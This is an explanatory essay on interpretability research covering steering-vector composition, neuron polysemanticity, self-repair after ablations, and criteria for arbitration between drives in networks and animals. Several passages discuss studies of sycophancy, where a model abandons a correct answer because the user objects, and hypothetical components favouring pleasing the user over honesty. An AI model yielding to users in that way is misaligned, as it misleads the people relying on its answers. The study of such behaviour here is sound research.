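Gurgurov and colleagues had trouble combining steering vectors for languages and behaviors even though the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with low cosines between them. This suggests that overlap between directions is not the main reason that steering vectors interfere. In nine models, they steered toward one of nine languages and one of 14 behavioral directions at once. With constant strengths chosen for each vector alone, the average score was 49.6. Gates that adjusted each strength to the context raised the average to 64.8 when trained separately for each vector and to 82.5 when trained together. Asking for both the language and the behavior in the prompt instead scored 72.4.

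These scores are harmonic means of several measures, which fall sharply when any one measure is low, so they can't be read as interaction contrasts. The paper's tests of general knowledge come closer to providing one. Averaged over two Llama models, accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two. If the losses from the two vectors added, accuracy with both would be about 54%, so the contrast is roughly −12 points. However, this compares averages over different sets of vectors, and accuracy also has scale problems.

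To describe what happens in the residual stream, Gurgurov and colleagues define an interference ratio,

‖Δ_A + Δ_B‖ / (|α_A| + |α_B|)

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the vectors that the two interventions add and α_A and α_B are their strengths. A ratio of 1 means that nothing cancels. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it averaged 0.736 for constant strengths, 0.765 for separately trained gates and 0.793 for gates trained together.

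But two perpendicular vectors of equal strength have a ratio of 0.707, even though neither cancels any of the other. If one is three times as strong as the other, the ratio is 0.79. The measured values are therefore close to those for perpendicular vectors, and differences in relative strength could account for the increase. The ratio also doesn't measure how later layers respond, which is where the interaction must arise. Joint training did change the gates considerably. Both had the same sign in 39% of cases, down from 71%, while both tended to act more strongly at the same time.

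Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied two overlapping directions, one for yielding, when a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects, and one for updating, when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The cosine between them was typically about 0.6, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across four models and four datasets. This fits their finding that a model trained to yield less would often update less too.

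The yielding and updating vectors may overlap because the features are related, rather than because the network packs unrelated features into too few dimensions. Both vectors compare activations after a follow-up message with activations when there was none, so both will include anything the model represents about receiving a second message. Yielding and updating also both involve changing an answer, so they may share computation. We should expect related features to overlap even in a network with plenty of dimensions.

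Ma and colleagues then tried to separate the directions by subtracting from each vector its component along the other. A setting counted as selective if it improved both updating scores without increasing yielding. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36 overall, and from 0 to 3 in Llama-3.2-3B, but fell from 2 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the changes in yielding and the two updating scores had random, independent signs, 4 or 5 of the 36 settings would qualify, and more would if the two updating scores tended to move together. Ma and colleagues call the result modest and dependent on the model.

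The geometry suggests one reason to expect little. Each new vector is perpendicular to the other's original version, but the two new vectors are not perpendicular to each other. If the originals have a cosine of 0.6, the new pair has a cosine of −0.6. If an experimenter scales both new vectors to length one, then subtracts the yielding vector and adds the updating vector in equal amounts, the activation moves in the same direction as it would with the original pair, but twice as far. Adjusting only one of the two vectors would give a perpendicular pair.

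Even perpendicular vectors can combine in unexpected ways. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each produced a different behavior, but adding them together produced an unrelated third behavior. If neither vector produces the third behavior alone, nearly all of their joint effect on it comes from interaction. Hewitt also trained a single vector that produced four different behaviors at four different strengths.

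Gradient descent found these vectors specifically to behave this way, so one could object that they are artificial. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider differences between average activations more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. The experiments show that language models can respond to a sum of vectors in ways one wouldn't predict from either vector alone, but not how often this happens with vectors that weren't trained for it.

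### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain mixed (polysemantic) neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, but either can occur without the other. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular features away from the neuron axes makes every neuron mixed without creating any overlap. For example, two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both activate both neurons, yet a linear readout can separate them perfectly. Neurons that each respond to only one thing can also write to overlapping directions. The one-layer model above has 1,024 neurons and a stream of 256 dimensions, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap regardless of what the neurons respond to.

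In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are less mixed than most of the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reexamined an image model that had supplied much of the early evidence for superposition, and attributed its confusing neurons to architectural problems and weak tools. With newer architectural features and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single concept.

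Anthropic's research supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into a larger set of features.

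In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter at a time in a Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The paper still describes some neurons as truly mixed.

The critics object to different parts of the argument. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity measurement in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the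 largest, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

The evidence about what neurons mean is fairly good, since two companies reached similar conclusions with different methods. If it holds up, ablating a neuron will seldom disturb two unrelated concepts on the same input, which removes one way for neuron ablations to interact. We can infer much less from it about the residual stream. If 286,000 neurons wrote with equal strength and each overlapped a given readout by only 0.01, with random signs, their combined cross-talk would be about five times the output of a single neuron. The weight from "IN" to "utions" lies on a path that bypasses the neurons, so it would remain even if every neuron represented a single concept.

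## Self-repair: when later components offset an ablation

Later components of a network often compensate for the ablation of an earlier one, an effect called self-repair. Ablating the earlier component then does less damage than its normal contribution suggests. The two ablations interact because the rest of the damage appears only when the experimenter also ablates the later components that compensated.

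### Backups and erasers

Suppose a primary component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. In one network, a backup adds 1.5 to the same logit, but only when the primary's output is missing. In another, an eraser subtracts 75% of whatever the primary adds.

| Second component | Neither ablated | Primary ablated | Second ablated | Both ablated | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
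| Eraser | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 |

Ablating the primary component lowers the logit by only 0.5 in both networks, and the interaction contrast is the same. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter has to ablate the second component alone. This leaves the logit unchanged in the network with the backup but raises it by 1.5 in the network with the eraser.

The contrast always equals the repair with its sign reversed. The second component contributes f(neither) − f(second ablated) while the primary is intact and f(primary ablated) − f(both) after the primary is ablated. The repair is the increase from the first expression to the second, and the contrast is the first minus the second.

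The backup needs a threshold, but the eraser only multiplies its input by −0.75, so self-repair can occur in a network where every step is linear. Ablating the eraser still interacts with ablating the primary, because zeroing the eraser changes how much of the primary's output reaches the logit.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 Small solves the names task described earlier. Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and raise its logit. To the researchers' surprise, ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

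*Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured the change. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups, unlike the one in the example, were already active before the removal, and their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding them at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. These are the eleven heads mentioned earlier, whose joint ablation does nearly twice the damage of the separate ablations combined.

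In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't depend on it, although dropout may still contribute in GPT-2.

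McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small suppresses copying by earlier layers. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war". On the names task, this head and a similar one lower the correct name's logit because the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are ablated, there is less copying to suppress. The two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and more once the name movers are ablated.

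### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect outside these narrow tasks. They defined a head's direct effect, DE, as its contribution to the logit of the correct next token, with the final denominator fixed at its original value. They then measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δ is the change after an ablation. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

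For the main test, they ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of The Pile and replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over the tokens. The same happened in other Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B. Since a head usually matters on only a few tokens, they also examined the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, and found self-repair there too for many heads in later layers.

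Self-repair varies a lot between tokens, which the averages don't show. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's lost direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M, there was no clear relation between its direct effect on a token and the damage from ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clean explanation.

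### Repair by the denominator

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer reads their output. Only the final normalization could be responsible. If its denominator is S before the ablation and S′ afterwards, then for such a head

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

The first term is the change from rescaling the original logit, and the second is the lost direct effect, also rescaled. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The terms are +0.20 and −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and self-repair is 0.19. If the denominator instead shrinks by 5%, the new logit is 9.5/0.95 = 10, and the ablation appears to have no effect.

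Rushing and Nanda suggest that the denominator shrinks because components often write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the stream. They checked this on one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect:

| What replaced the head's output | Tokens on which the denominator shrank |
|---|---|
| Its output on other text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
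| Zero | 100% |

They picked this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages may be lower for others.

They also estimated that LayerNorm repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. This figure is rough because the ratio of repair to direct effect is extreme on some tokens, so they capped it between 0% and 100% before averaging. They note that the average could also be 30% if LayerNorm repaired more than the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, not of all self-repair.

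This kind of repair multiplies the logits of right and wrong answers by the same factor, without restoring the information that the head supplied. Its size therefore depends on whether we measure a logit or a logit difference. With S/S′ at 1.02, it adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but 0.04 to a logit difference of 2.

### Repair by neurons and heads

Some neurons in the final MLP layer work like the eraser in the example. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before that layer in Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most on a given token had usually lowered the right answer's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest one restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among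 the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair on the names task into parts that add up exactly to the total. When they ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to retrieving the right name, the repair was 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 by suppressing less, the remaining heads and MLP layers 0.51, and the final normalization 0.14. The normalization's share may be small partly because they measured a logit difference.

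They also found that larger models repaired less. When ablating heads in Pythia models removed a contribution of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up only about 0.12. The smaller model's copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so the logit can rise more when they suppress less. An interaction caused by self-repair in a small model may therefore be much weaker in a large one, at least on this task.

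Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the claim that self-repair has no single explanation. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than deleting it. If later components switch on only when the signal is lost, their contributions should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later directions tested changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these directions worked against the signal. They conclude that an ablation releases opposition that was already present.

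The lines also predicted intermediate steps that the researchers had left out of the fit, which is good evidence against a sharp switch. However, they tested only one task, and they chose directions whose weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The denominator explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This figure is hard to compare with the 30% estimate because reversing a signal may not shorten the stream the way removing it does.

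The effects of ablations can fail to add up even when the response is a straight line, as in the eraser. In models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both changed the later directions by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the fact that when they hold only one neuron, the other is free and carries part of the signal.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

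Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only undamaged sequences. When they then corrupted 40% of the positions, the ten-layer model still gave the right continuation about half the time.

To find where the recovery happened, they inserted activations from the undamaged sequence at different positions. In the first layer, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions mattered more, and by the end nearly all the effect was at the last position. Five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift. Ablating all eight heads in a single layer of the ten-layer model left accuracy, averaged over the layers, close to normal,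 so recovery does not depend on one specialized set of heads.

Garg and Beck treat this as related to self-repair after an ablation but distinct from it. Many parts of a number sequence show the same rule, so the model may simply infer the rule from the uncorrupted numbers. This redundancy would still make two corruptions interact, because losing one copy of a fact has little effect unless the other is also lost.

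### Is self-repair mechanical or learned?

The denominator's part is mechanical, although training affects how large it is, because training determines how far the components' outputs align.

The rest depends on what the network has learned. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the denominators fixed, the backup heads' effect still grew about 80% as much as it did without that constraint. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen because their removal did similar damage, did not expose the same backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) made a similar comparison in a vision model, using disturbances that matched an ablation in size but were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation there depended on the block's content rather than the size of the disturbance.

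Further training can also strengthen self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning on the names task increased the repair after one name mover was ablated. Training also produces the tendency, described earlier, of adjacent layers to counteract each other. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's training, but it had appeared by 21%. This tendency can't be the whole cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it and still repairs ablations.

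Learned self-repair may not have developed to repair damage, since a model in normal use never has a head removed. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so rewards robustness, but they did not test this. Removing the direct effect of head 7 in layer 10, which performs copy suppression, changes GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The head may therefore exist to curb overconfident copying, with self-repair as a side effect.

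### The iterative-inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the iterative-inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. Several heads may be able to make the same correction. The first one makes it and leaves a signal that it has been made, which suppresses the later heads. If an experimenter removes the first head, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

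Some heads respond to their own output in this way. Rushing and Nanda multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the stream that the head reads, and the head's direct effect fell. They also found that backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, so these heads do more than compensate for ablated ones.

In another test, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. This is weaker evidence, because the change removes the output of every layer in between, including the name movers' output.

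Some evidence also suggests that the hypothesis does not hold in general. Some heads respond to their own output by contributing more. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that heads that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, do not undergo self-repair. The hypothesis may therefore apply to simple jobs that many heads can do, but not to circuits that need several steps in sequence.

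### Why a second drive is unnecessary

Suppose ablating a component linked to honesty changes little, but ablating a second component as well has a large effect. This doesn't show that the second component belongs to a rival drive, meaning a learned disposition toward some other outcome. The backup name movers produce the same pattern, and they favor the same name as the heads they replace. If iterative inference is right, every layer involved is improving a single prediction. The repair wouldn't depend on what the components favor if the denominator is responsible.

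Copy-suppression heads push against the model's answer without promoting a particular alternative, although this can make them look like components that support a competing answer. They lower the logit of whichever earlier word the model is about to repeat, so such a head would suppress an honest answer and a flattering one alike if each repeated a word from the prompt.

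## What would count as arbitration between drives

To show that a network arbitrates between drives, a researcher needs a definition of arbitration that the network could fail to meet in an experiment, because an interaction between interventions does not by itself show that a drive exists.

### Three conditions

A drive is a learned disposition toward a particular outcome, such as reaching food or pleasing the user. Arbitration is a process that compares what distinct drives favor and settles which prevails, or in what mixture. A network arbitrates between drives if it meets three conditions:

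1. Each drive has its own triggers, meaning inputs that activate it and not the other.
2. An experimenter can change each drive and leave the other intact.
3. A later variable depends on the comparison between the drives and controls the choice.

The second condition has a counterpart in psychology. *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models* (Kersten, 2016) describes the psychologist Saul Sternberg's definition of the modules of a mental process as distinct parts that can each change without affecting the others. To test this for drives, an experimenter needs situations where only one drive is relevant. When both are relevant, weakening either one can change the choice, so the choice does not show whether the other drive stayed intact.

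For the third condition, let a and b be the strengths of two drives and let the later variable be d = a − b. Raising a by 1 should change d as much as lowering b by 1, and raising both by 1 should leave d unchanged. Holding d fixed should block the effect of both drives on the choice. Setting d directly should change the choice even though a and b stay the same.

This condition is easy to meet on its own, because when a network picks between two options, the difference between their final logits always controls the choice, whether or not any drives feed into it. Evidence for arbitration therefore depends mostly on the first two conditions. A variable that appears well before the output and influences several later steps would be more informative than the logit difference.

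### Hunger and thirst in mice

Animal experiments show what meeting these conditions might look like. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) repeatedly offered mice a choice between a food spout and a water spout. Mice deprived of food mostly chose food, and mice deprived of water mostly chose water, so each need has its own trigger. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* separates the triggers further by using one tone to signal that food was available and another to signal that water was. The mice took the test after a night without food or without water, but not both.

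Richman and colleagues changed thirst directly by using light to activate neurons that normally respond when body fluids become too concentrated. Mice that had eaten and drunk their fill began to choose water again, and hungry mice often switched from food to water. This meets half of the second condition, which also requires a change to hunger that leaves thirst intact.

For the third condition, they recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in mice that were both hungry and thirsty. In the second before each trial began, about 20% of the neurons carried information about what the mouse would choose, and the neurons' combined activity predicted the choice with high accuracy. To show that this activity also controls the choice, an experimenter would have to set it directly.

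When the two needs were about equal, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time, and when they switched, they did so abruptly. Relative need affected the odds of each choice, but the previous choice was a better predictor. Arbitration between drives can therefore be slow and partly random.

### From an interaction to a second drive

The inference from interaction to drives has two premises and a conclusion:

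1. In a network with one objective, separate interventions add.
2. These two interventions do not add.
3. So the network has more than one drive.

Even if both premises were true, they would show only that the network does not have exactly one objective. It might have none, since it could consist of habits, such as repeating a recent word, that are not directed at any outcome.

The second premise depends on the scale of measurement, since the effects of two interventions can add in log-odds but interact in probability. The first premise is false because shared denominators, softmax, saturating units, overlapping directions and self-repair can all make interventions interact in a network with one objective. Subtracting these mechanical interactions would not save the premise, because some objectives require an interaction.

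### Task interaction

Suppose an agent has a single objective, to maximize its expected reward. One intervention raises its estimate of the probability of a reward from 0.5 to 1, and another raises its estimate of the reward's worth from 2 to 4. The expected value is:

| | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability 1 | 2 | 4 |

The interaction contrast is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = +1. This is a task interaction, meaning that the objective requires it. An agent would be making a mistake if the effects of the interventions were additive here.

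Taking logarithms removes the contrast, because it turns the product into a sum. But the agent's choices may depend on the expected value itself. If the alternative is a guaranteed reward of 3, the agent should take it in three of the four cases and gamble only when both interventions are in place. An experimenter who saw this might think that the second intervention had released a suppressed appetite for risk.

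Task interactions can also be negative. Suppose an agent's only goal is to reach some cheese, and the value of its plan is 5 by a short route and 4 by a long one. Blocking the short route lowers the value to 4, blocking the long route leaves it at 5, and blocking both lowers it to 0. The contrast is 0 − 4 − 5 + 5 = −4. The backup heads described earlier produce the same pattern, but here it follows from having one goal and two routes to it.

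An interaction can be both mechanical and required by the task, as when a gated neuron multiplies probability by worth. A task interaction is distinctive because its size can be predicted from the task. Any network that estimates expected value correctly should give +1 in the example, whatever its architecture. The contrast from a shared denominator depends instead on things like the length of the activation vector, and arbitrary interventions can also produce it.

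### Two drives that add

Additive effects also don't show that an agent has only a single drive. Let the log-odds of choosing food over water equal hunger minus thirst, and let both start at 3, so the log-odds are 0. Lowering hunger by 1 changes the log-odds to −1, lowering thirst by 2 changes them to +2, and doing both changes them to +1. The interaction contrast is 1 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = 0. If hunger and thirst have separate triggers and an experimenter can change each alone, this agent meets all three conditions even though the two interventions don't interact.

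Psychologists have long drawn almost the opposite inference from the one about drives, and *Reading Aloud* explains it for reaction times. If two factors have additive effects on the average time a task takes, researchers infer that the factors affect separate stages of processing, whereas if the factors interact, they infer that both affect at least one common stage.

Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, illustrates this with an experiment in which people named the color of a printed word. Their response time depended on the color's saturation and on whether the word matched the color, as when "red" is printed in red. The two effects were additive. This fits a process in which people first discriminate the color and then retrieve its name, with each factor affecting only one of the two steps.

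Sternberg warns that additivity supports this account but does not prove it. Other models also predict additive times, although all those known in 2013 assumed that the factors selectively influenced distinct processes. Critics had proposed a single-process model, but Sternberg points out that its simulated effects did not add. A mismatched word added 1.77 units of time at the lowest saturation, 1.00 at the middle level and 1.47 at the highest.

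The psychologists' inference is based on the fact that if one stage begins when another ends, their durations sum to the total time. The inference about drives lacks this basis, because a network's logit is not a total of durations and later layers can combine earlier results in many ways. So neither inference applies to a network without further evidence about how it computes the measured quantity.

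### One utility with two terms

A harder question for the definition is whether two drives differ from a single utility with two terms, such as food and water. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Russell and Zimdars, describes agents that seem to fit both descriptions. Each agent contains several subagents with separate reward functions. For every possible action, each subagent reports a Q-value, the expected total of its own future reward. A central arbitrator adds the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

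Whether the agent behaves like one with a single utility depends on how the subagents learn. If they use Sarsa, which estimates the value of what the whole agent goes on to do, the agent reaches the best policy for the total reward. If they use Q-learning, it does not, because each subagent estimates values as if it would make all the later choices itself.

For example, suppose one path leads to a fork where the agent can take either 4 units of food or 4 of water. Another path leads to 2.5 units of each, a total of 5. Under Q-learning, the food and water subagents each assign the fork a value of 4, so the arbitrator adds these to get 8 and chooses the fork, where the agent gets only 4. Under Sarsa, the subagents' values reflect that the agent can take only one of the two, so they sum to 4 at the fork and the arbitrator chooses the other path.

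The Sarsa agent chooses exactly as a single agent with one combined reward should, so an experimenter cannot tell from its choices that it has two parts. The two parts are visible in its internals, where an experimenter could alter the food subagent and leave the water subagent alone. By the definition, this agent therefore has two drives, and the summation is the arbitration between them.

A network trained on the combined reward might compute only the total value of each action, in which case there may be no intervention that changes the value of food alone. It might instead compute the two terms separately. If each term also has its own triggers, the network meets the definition, and "one utility with two terms" and "two drives" describe the same network. A utility function specifies which choices are best, and different kinds of computation can produce those choices. For example, Juozapaitis,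 Koul and colleagues split an agent's reward into meaningful types and keep a separate value for each, so that they can explain a choice as a trade-off among the types. Their learning method still provably reaches an optimal policy.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that an agent with many drives can still have one utility. A fixed formula can combine several drives into a single number. If the drives' weights vary with context, the formula can take the context as part of its input state. They argue that some drives don't fit this treatment because of their form. Body temperature, for instance, has lethal limits, so an animal has to keep it within bounds and gains nothing by maximizing it.

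Suppose an animal must keep its risk of injury at or below 10%. One food source yields 10 units at a risk of 20%, and another yields 2 units at no risk. The animal does best by visiting each source half the time, which yields 6 units on average at 10% risk. If the animal maximizes expected reward, no single reward function explains a strict preference for this mixture. The mixture's expected reward is an average of the expected rewards from the two sources, so always visiting one of them must be at least as good.

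Such a preference would be evidence against the animal maximizing a single reward, but not clear evidence for two drives, since the animal could have one drive for food and a fixed rule about risk. It would also be hard to detect in a language model, because language models usually sample their words at random, and a mixture of choices may reflect only the sampling.

### Attention that selects a goal

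Suppose an attention head reads from two earlier positions, one representing the goal of answering honestly and the other the goal of pleasing the user. If their scores are 2 and 1, softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and later layers act on the mixture. Interventions on the two scores will generally interact because the weights share a denominator. This interaction is mechanical, but the head also compares the two goals and sets how much each contributes to the mixture.

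An interaction can be both mechanical and part of arbitration, because "mechanical" describes how the interaction arises and "arbitration" describes what the network uses the computation for. A head uses the same softmax formula to weigh two goals as it does to select which of two names to copy. To decide whether the head is arbitrating between the goals, a researcher has to find out whether they are drives, with their own triggers and separate effects, and whether the softmax mixture controls the answer.

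Two goals may not be two separate drives. If both come from instructions in the prompt, the network may have a single learned disposition to follow instructions, and an attention head that seems to arbitrate between them may only be selecting which instruction to follow. Rewording the prompt could then remove either goal, but there would be only one drive to weaken.

### A switch set by context

A network can also have two drives without arbitrating between them. Compare two agents in a maze that both go to the cheese when it is within 5 squares and otherwise head for a corner. In the first, the pull of the cheese is 10 divided by its distance, the pull of the corner is always 2, and the stronger pull wins. The second agent has a switch that depends only on the distance.

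The two agents normally behave identically. But if an experimenter halves the pull of the cheese, the first agent starts to ignore cheese more than 2.5 squares away. The second agent's switching point stays at 5 squares because nothing in it compares the pulls, so it fails the third condition. One could say that the comparison happened during training and left the agent with a rule.

Interventions on the second agent can still interact strongly. Suppose the cheese is far away, so the agent is heading for the corner. Disabling the cheese drive alone changes nothing, and flipping the switch alone sends the agent to the cheese. Doing both leaves the agent unable to seek cheese, so it doesn't reach the cheese. If f is 1 when the agent reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, the contrast is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1.

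The opposite case, arbitration without two drives, occurs in monkeys. Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, had monkeys choose between two pictures. In some blocks of trials the reward depended on the picture and in others on the side of the screen, and the monkeys had to work out which. The model that best fit their choices has one system that learns about pictures, another that learns about sides, and a weight between them that shifts toward the more reliable system.

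The two systems are at least partly separable. In this task, damage to the ventral striatum significantly impaired performance only in blocks where the picture mattered. Damage to the amygdala impaired performance in both kinds of block, which Woo and colleagues attribute partly to the weighting of the two systems. But both systems predict how to get the same reward, so finding the process that weighs them does not establish that there are two drives.

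### The maze agent

In the maze network introduced earlier, subtracting a cheese vector and adding a corner vector produced both effects at once. The network's behavior without any intervention also seems to involve two goals. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to go to the cheese.

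These results fit shard theory, a view proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also supervised the maze study. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), they propose that human values are influences on decisions ("shards") that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For instance, someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding becomes more likely to have the thoughts that led to it. Applied to the maze, the theory suggests a cheese shard and a corner shard. The cheese shard would be most active when the cheese is near the mouse and near the corner, as it was in training.

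The straight-line distance is the most interesting of the three predictors because an agent that discounts delayed rewards should be influenced by the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues take the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. They are less sure of this effect than of the effect of the number of steps. The two distances are highly correlated (0.89), which makes their effects hard to separate. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, and leaving out the number of steps instead lowers it to 81.9%.

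Someone who favors a single utility can accept all of this. The utility would have a term for the cheese and a term for the corner, and the cheese term would depend on all three distances. The two vectors should then compose, since each changes a different term. The corner vector might instead change what the network perceives. That would fit how Turner made it, by comparing a maze with a version in which the highest reachable square on the right was higher up. The cheese vector may work similarly, since subtracting it often has the same effect on behavior as hiding the cheese.

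The evidence for two drives does not fully meet the three conditions. The triggers overlap, because the mouse's pursuit of cheese depends on how near the cheese is to the corner. There is better evidence that the drives can change separately. Eleven channels in the middle of the network track the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Another network, trained with the cheese always in the corner square, heads for the corner and never goes out of its way for cheese, so the tendency to go to the corner can develop without the pursuit of cheese. But Mini and colleagues did not identify a variable that holds the comparison between cheese and corner.

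The number of drives may also not be two. In their first account of the work, Mini and colleagues asked whether a conflict between a corner shard and a cheese shard was a reasonable description, and answered "Not quite". In some mazes, which they had at first dismissed as exceptions, the mouse goes to neither the corner nor the cheese.

### Is the number of goals a matter of description?

Both sides can explain the maze results, so "one goal or several" may be only a choice of description. Any two terms can be added into one utility, and any utility can be split into terms. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, which is sympathetic to shard theory, criticizes the theory for having no way to quantify its concepts, which makes its explanations hard to prove wrong. Utility functions have a similar weakness, because if a utility can depend on any feature of the situation,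 someone can find one to fit almost any set of choices after the fact.

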